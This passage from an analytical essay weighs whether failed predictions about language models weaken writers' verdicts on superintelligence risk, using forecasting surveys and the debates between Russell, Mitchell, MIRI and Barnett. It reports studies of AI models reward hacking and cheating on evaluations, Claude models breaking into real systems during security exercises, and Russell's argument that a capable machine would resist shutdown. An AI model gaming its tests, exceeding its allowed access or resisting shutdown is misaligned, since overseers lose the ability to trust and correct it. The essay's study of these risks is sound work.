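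Careful wording reduces such disputes but does not end them. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the full task descriptions from the 2016 survey, and some leave a lot to judgment. For instance, a telephone banking system must not annoy customers more than human staff do. Levermore counted ten successes by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15. Bets like Marcus and Brundage's therefore need judges as well as a list of tasks.

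## Do failed capability claims weaken the verdicts on risk?

Underestimating language models does not by itself show whether a writer was wrong about the danger of superintelligence. Most of the writers who underestimated them also thought that fears of superintelligence were mistaken or premature, but Russell made much the same mistake about language and reached the opposite verdict on risk.

An error about capability can still weaken an author's verdict on risk in two ways. The author may have used the failed claim as a premise, in which case the verdict loses some of its support. Or the error may give readers a reason to trust the author less on every subject, including risk. The probabilities in the next two subsections are illustrative unless attributed to a named person.

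### When the failed claim is a premise

Suppose an author thinks superintelligence is too far off to worry about. The chance that it causes a catastrophe by some date is the product of two numbers:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(arrival by that date) × *P*(catastrophe | arrival)

If an author gives such a machine a 5% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5%. If rapid progress raises the chance of arrival to 60%, the risk rises twelvefold to 6%, even though the author still thinks the machine would be just as dangerous.

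A failed claim about language seldom justifies such a large jump, because following a story is only one part of human-level intelligence. The effect is greatest when an author thought a single obstacle blocked everything else. In surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047 after ChatGPT, a much smaller change than the one in the example.

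Scott Alexander described a longer version of the calculation in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book, want to ban research on more capable AI. A sceptic can estimate how long such AI will take to build, then to spread through the economy, and then to become more powerful than people. With enough steps, the danger may seem a century away. Alexander finds it hard to choose numbers that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within a decade. That range is a judgment, and anyone who thinks one step nearly impossible will get a lower figure. But faster AI research may also bring the later steps sooner, so treating the steps as independent can make the risk look too small.

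### When the failure lowers trust

Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that an author's judgment about AI is reliable. A reliable author would make a claim that fails in this way with probability 0.4, and an unreliable one with probability 0.8. After the claim fails, Bayes's rule gives

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54

How far trust falls depends on how much more likely poor judges are than good ones to make the mistake. If good judges make it 70% of the time, trust falls only to 0.67. The 70% figure is probably closer to the truth for language, since authors with very different theories made similar errors. Some failed claims also share a cause, so counting each one separately would lower trust too much. Marcus and Davis were wrong about when machines would read and about whether deep learning would make that possible, but both errors came largely from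 underestimating what a network could learn from text.

Trusting an author less moves readers towards what they would have believed without the author, not towards the opposite verdict. If the author puts the risk at 0.1% and the reader would otherwise say 5%, weighting these by trust gives about 1.6% before the capability claim failed and 2.4% after. Losing a premise can therefore matter much more than losing some trust, but only for authors who relied on that premise.

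### Which verdicts lose a premise

The authors who played down superintelligence gave three main kinds of reason: it was far away, the idea of a brilliant but disastrously literal machine made no sense, or other harms were more pressing. Some gave more than one.

| Author | Main grounds for the verdict | Effect of the failed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Larson | Distance: machine learning cannot lead to general intelligence, and nobody knows what could. | Loses much of its support |
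| Wooldridge | Distance: software improves slowly, and nobody understands general intelligence. Other harms are more pressing. | The argument from distance is weaker. |
| Mitchell | Distance. A superintelligence without common sense or values may be incoherent. Other harms are more pressing. | The argument from distance is weaker; the argument from incoherence needs a separate test. |
| Marcus and Davis | More pressing harms: people will rely on machines that lack common sense. | Models have more common sense than expected, but their unreliability is still a danger. |
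| Collins | People cannot build what they do not understand. Clever machines need not want power. Deference to machines is more pressing. | The first reason is much weaker; the others do not depend on the failed claim. |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | Machines that can reason about regret could learn to be responsible. | None, though Pearl no longer trusts this to keep machines under control |
| Russell | A warning: a capable machine with the wrong objective could escape correction. | The main argument survives and is more urgent, but some of its examples are weaker. |

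The failed claims weaken Larson's verdict most, because it rested mainly on the view that nobody was on the way to building a superintelligent machine. If machine learning can produce plausible explanations and major proofs, his main reason for that view is much weaker. The models' poor judgment of research ideas still gives it some support.

Wooldridge argued that faster hardware would not bring the singularity because the real limit was software. But greater computing power was one of the main reasons language models improved, so hardware mattered more than he allowed. He was right that nobody understood how the mind produces general intelligence, but developers built models that use language well without needing a theory of how people use it. This also undermines Collins's argument that people cannot build machines as sensitive to context as themselves.

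Collins's other argument, that a clever machine need not want power, has nothing to do with language. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly said that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that even without such an instinct, a machine would avoid being switched off and would gather resources, because both help with almost any objective, and "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead". This is a reason to expect such behaviour from a machine that plans well over long periods, but it doesn't show that every capable machine will plan that way.

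### Distance and more pressing harms

Even if superintelligence is far off, it doesn't follow that there is no reason for concern. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni inferred that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself, though he was worried about the risk.

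An earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Bostrom also wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought that, because companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. As with Russell's asteroid, it is reassuring that superintelligence may be far off only if there is enough time to prepare for it.

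The argument that other harms are more pressing has a different weakness, since evidence that biased algorithms or fake news do serious harm is not evidence that a superintelligent machine would be safe. Alexander complained in his review that people often say the real danger is something other than superintelligence, when it could easily be both.

The argument makes more sense as advice about which harm to deal with first, but that advice depends partly on how soon the other might arrive. Wooldridge's complaint that talk of a robot takeover distracts people from algorithmic bias was therefore stronger in 2020 than it is now, even though algorithmic bias is no less harmful.

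### Would an intelligent machine share human values?

Mitchell argues that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. Her argument would bear on the risk even if superintelligence were close. If she is right, a machine intelligent enough to defeat humanity would also have enough common sense not to do so by accident.

Mitchell and Russell debated the risk in February 2021. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion called the pursuit of "true AI" a major threat to humanity's existence. Mitchell opposed it. CCC Blog's summary quotes her as saying that "we are far from reaching that stage" and that seventy years of research had shown AI to be much harder than expected. So here too she argued that such AI was far off. The progress of the next five years weakens that argument, but her argument about values does not depend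 on it.

Russell had answered a similar argument shortly before Mitchell published hers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had claimed that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals yet fail to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out. He cited Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

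This answers Brooks well but Mitchell only partly. A person types a destination into a car, whereas Mitchell expected a general intelligence's goals to develop with the rest of its mind. Still, even a mind that developed in human society can understand people without wishing them well. A successful fraudster, for example, has excellent social judgment and uses it against the victim.

People who fear superintelligence often agree with Mitchell that nobody knows how to insert a goal into a machine, and they find this alarming. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to human evolution. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a mixture of drives that now lead some to study quantum gravity and others to join celibate religious orders. Similarly, a machine trained to please its users might come to want something its developers never considered.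 Mitchell expects goals that develop along with intelligence to resemble ours, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they could be almost anything.

### Models that know better

Neither side had much evidence in 2019, because no machine then understood instructions well enough for anyone to tell whether it had misunderstood them or disregarded them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that cheated on programming and research tasks to get high scores. Older programs, such as one that played a boat-racing game, had also found unintended ways to score well, but they could not have known what their designers wanted. The newer models often knew, since when METR asked about what they had done, they could often say that it was not what the user intended. On one task, METR told a model not to cheat, and the instruction made almost no difference.

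The UK's AI Security Institute found the same problem in newer models. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. In some cases a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. In others the model described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding.

The most serious cases happened outside the test environments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it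 usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals beyond the assigned task.

These results show that a system can know what people want without reliably acting on it. AISI's comparison of models tests Mitchell's argument more directly. If good values came with intelligence, more capable models should cheat less, but AISI found no clear trend in either direction. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model.

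Other evidence supports that conclusion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident, its newer models took harmful actions much less often, though the company still considered the rates worrying. Developers can evidently reduce such behaviour, but doing so takes deliberate effort.

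Mitchell could reply that none of these systems has general intelligence, so they cannot refute a claim about machines that do. That is true, but it also means that nobody could test her claim until the dangerous machine existed. The evidence for Russell's argument is also limited. METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign and easy to spot. The Claude models pursued their exercises too hard, as one would expect from Russell's argument, but they did not try to gain power for other purposes. The results weaken Mitchell's reason for confidence, but they do not show that a superintelligence would be hostile.

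### Do models that understand people weaken the warnings?

Progress in language also counts against some who warned of catastrophe. Their best-known stories are about machines that take requests too literally, which current chatbots seldom do.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) started a long debate by applying this point to MIRI. Yudkowsky had written a parable in which a person who wants a genie to get his mother out of a burning building wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

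Matthew Barnett separated two problems that he thought MIRI had considered hard:

- **Specifying human values:** producing something that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, in a form that people can consult
- **Making a machine pursue them:** getting a powerful AI to act on those judgments

Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made the problem of specifying values look much easier. People could describe a situation to the model, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer. The model also generally did what users meant. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI not to understand them. He concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had thought.

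In the same post, Barnett set out the reply from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger that the difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values. Bensinger had titled an essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia but that "the hard bit is in making it care". On this view, GPT-4's good answers show only that the model knows what people value, which a superintelligence would know in any case.

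Barnett thought this reply left out part of the history. He quoted Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting human preferences "would be no easy task". He also argued that Bensinger's genie ignores what its owner intended because it cares too much about the badly written goal it received. Such a genie would be less of a problem if people could give it a good goal.

MIRI's members had also been wrong about when machines would understand language. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected the abilities of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before AI could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth’s destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspected that they were pessimistic about specifying values because they expected machines to understand language so late. If machines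 learned to understand people only just before they became dangerous, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make them safe.

Other critics doubted that GPT-4's judgment would be good enough. A model may give sensible answers about ordinary situations and still make mistakes about strange ones. A much more capable system that searched for the outcome the model rated highest might find one that the model had rated highly by mistake. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, but the objection concerns both how accurate the judgment is and how such a system would use it.

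A year later, Barnett regretted the wording of the post and restated its main idea. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety imagined a machine that would rigidly pursue a flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually follow instructions as the user intended, so he thought this worry did not describe them well. One reviewer of the post agreed that opinions had changed since 2007, when people concerned about AI thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely. Another called the post important but said the discussion had made little progress.

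Barnett was right about most everyday requests. The later evidence of cheating supports MIRI's point that a model may know what people value and still do something else. It also shows that developers can still make Mickey Mouse's mistake of specifying a goal badly, but in training rather than in the request. As METR explained, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, which can include cheating. A developer may give a clear instruction that the model understands, but train it with a scoring system that sometimes rewards breaking that instruction.

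Russell's warning is therefore weaker, but its main argument still holds, because training could still give a powerful machine the wrong objective. In the earlier illustration, a reader might lower the chance that arrival leads to catastrophe from 10% to 5% because models understand people so well. With a 60% chance of arrival, the risk would then be 3%, down from 6% but still six times the original 0.5%.

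### Were better forecasters more worried?

Readers can also apply the test of trust to people who warn of disaster. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, applied it to Yudkowsky, who has publicly put the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone at close to 100%. Garfinkel listed several failed forecasts, including an early prediction of near-term extinction from nanotechnology and a prediction that Yudkowsky's team could build artificial general intelligence before 2010, and concluded that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel acknowledged that the examples were "cherry-picked" and that the post mostly doesn't address the arguments for AI risk. The post is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's estimate, and the same standard should apply to the sceptics in the seven books.

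A handful of chosen errors cannot show whether accurate forecasters generally worry more or less about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides better evidence. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores a couple of years ahead to human extinction by 2100.

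The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their answers may partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general. Those who were best at predicting other participants' opinions gave lower estimates of every risk. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of discussion in which they could earn money for persuading others.

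There are reasons for some caution about these figures. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members take extinction risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "one in a million" instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk by a factor of about a million. The effect was probably smaller among people used to working with probabilities, but nobody had measured it in that group.

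The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. On the AI questions, participants had given low probabilities to results that models later achieved.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
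| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts, who gave higher estimates of risk, were thus less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters. But they also overestimated progress in other technologies. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid progress in technology generally.

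The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. In this group, a poor short-term record was little reason to adjust someone's estimate of catastrophic risk in either direction.

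That may be partly because the 38 questions were a weak test of judgment. Only some were about AI. Many concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple forecast of no change. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI extinction had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so short-term results could do little to show which group was right. They seem to have disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI became very capable.

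The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
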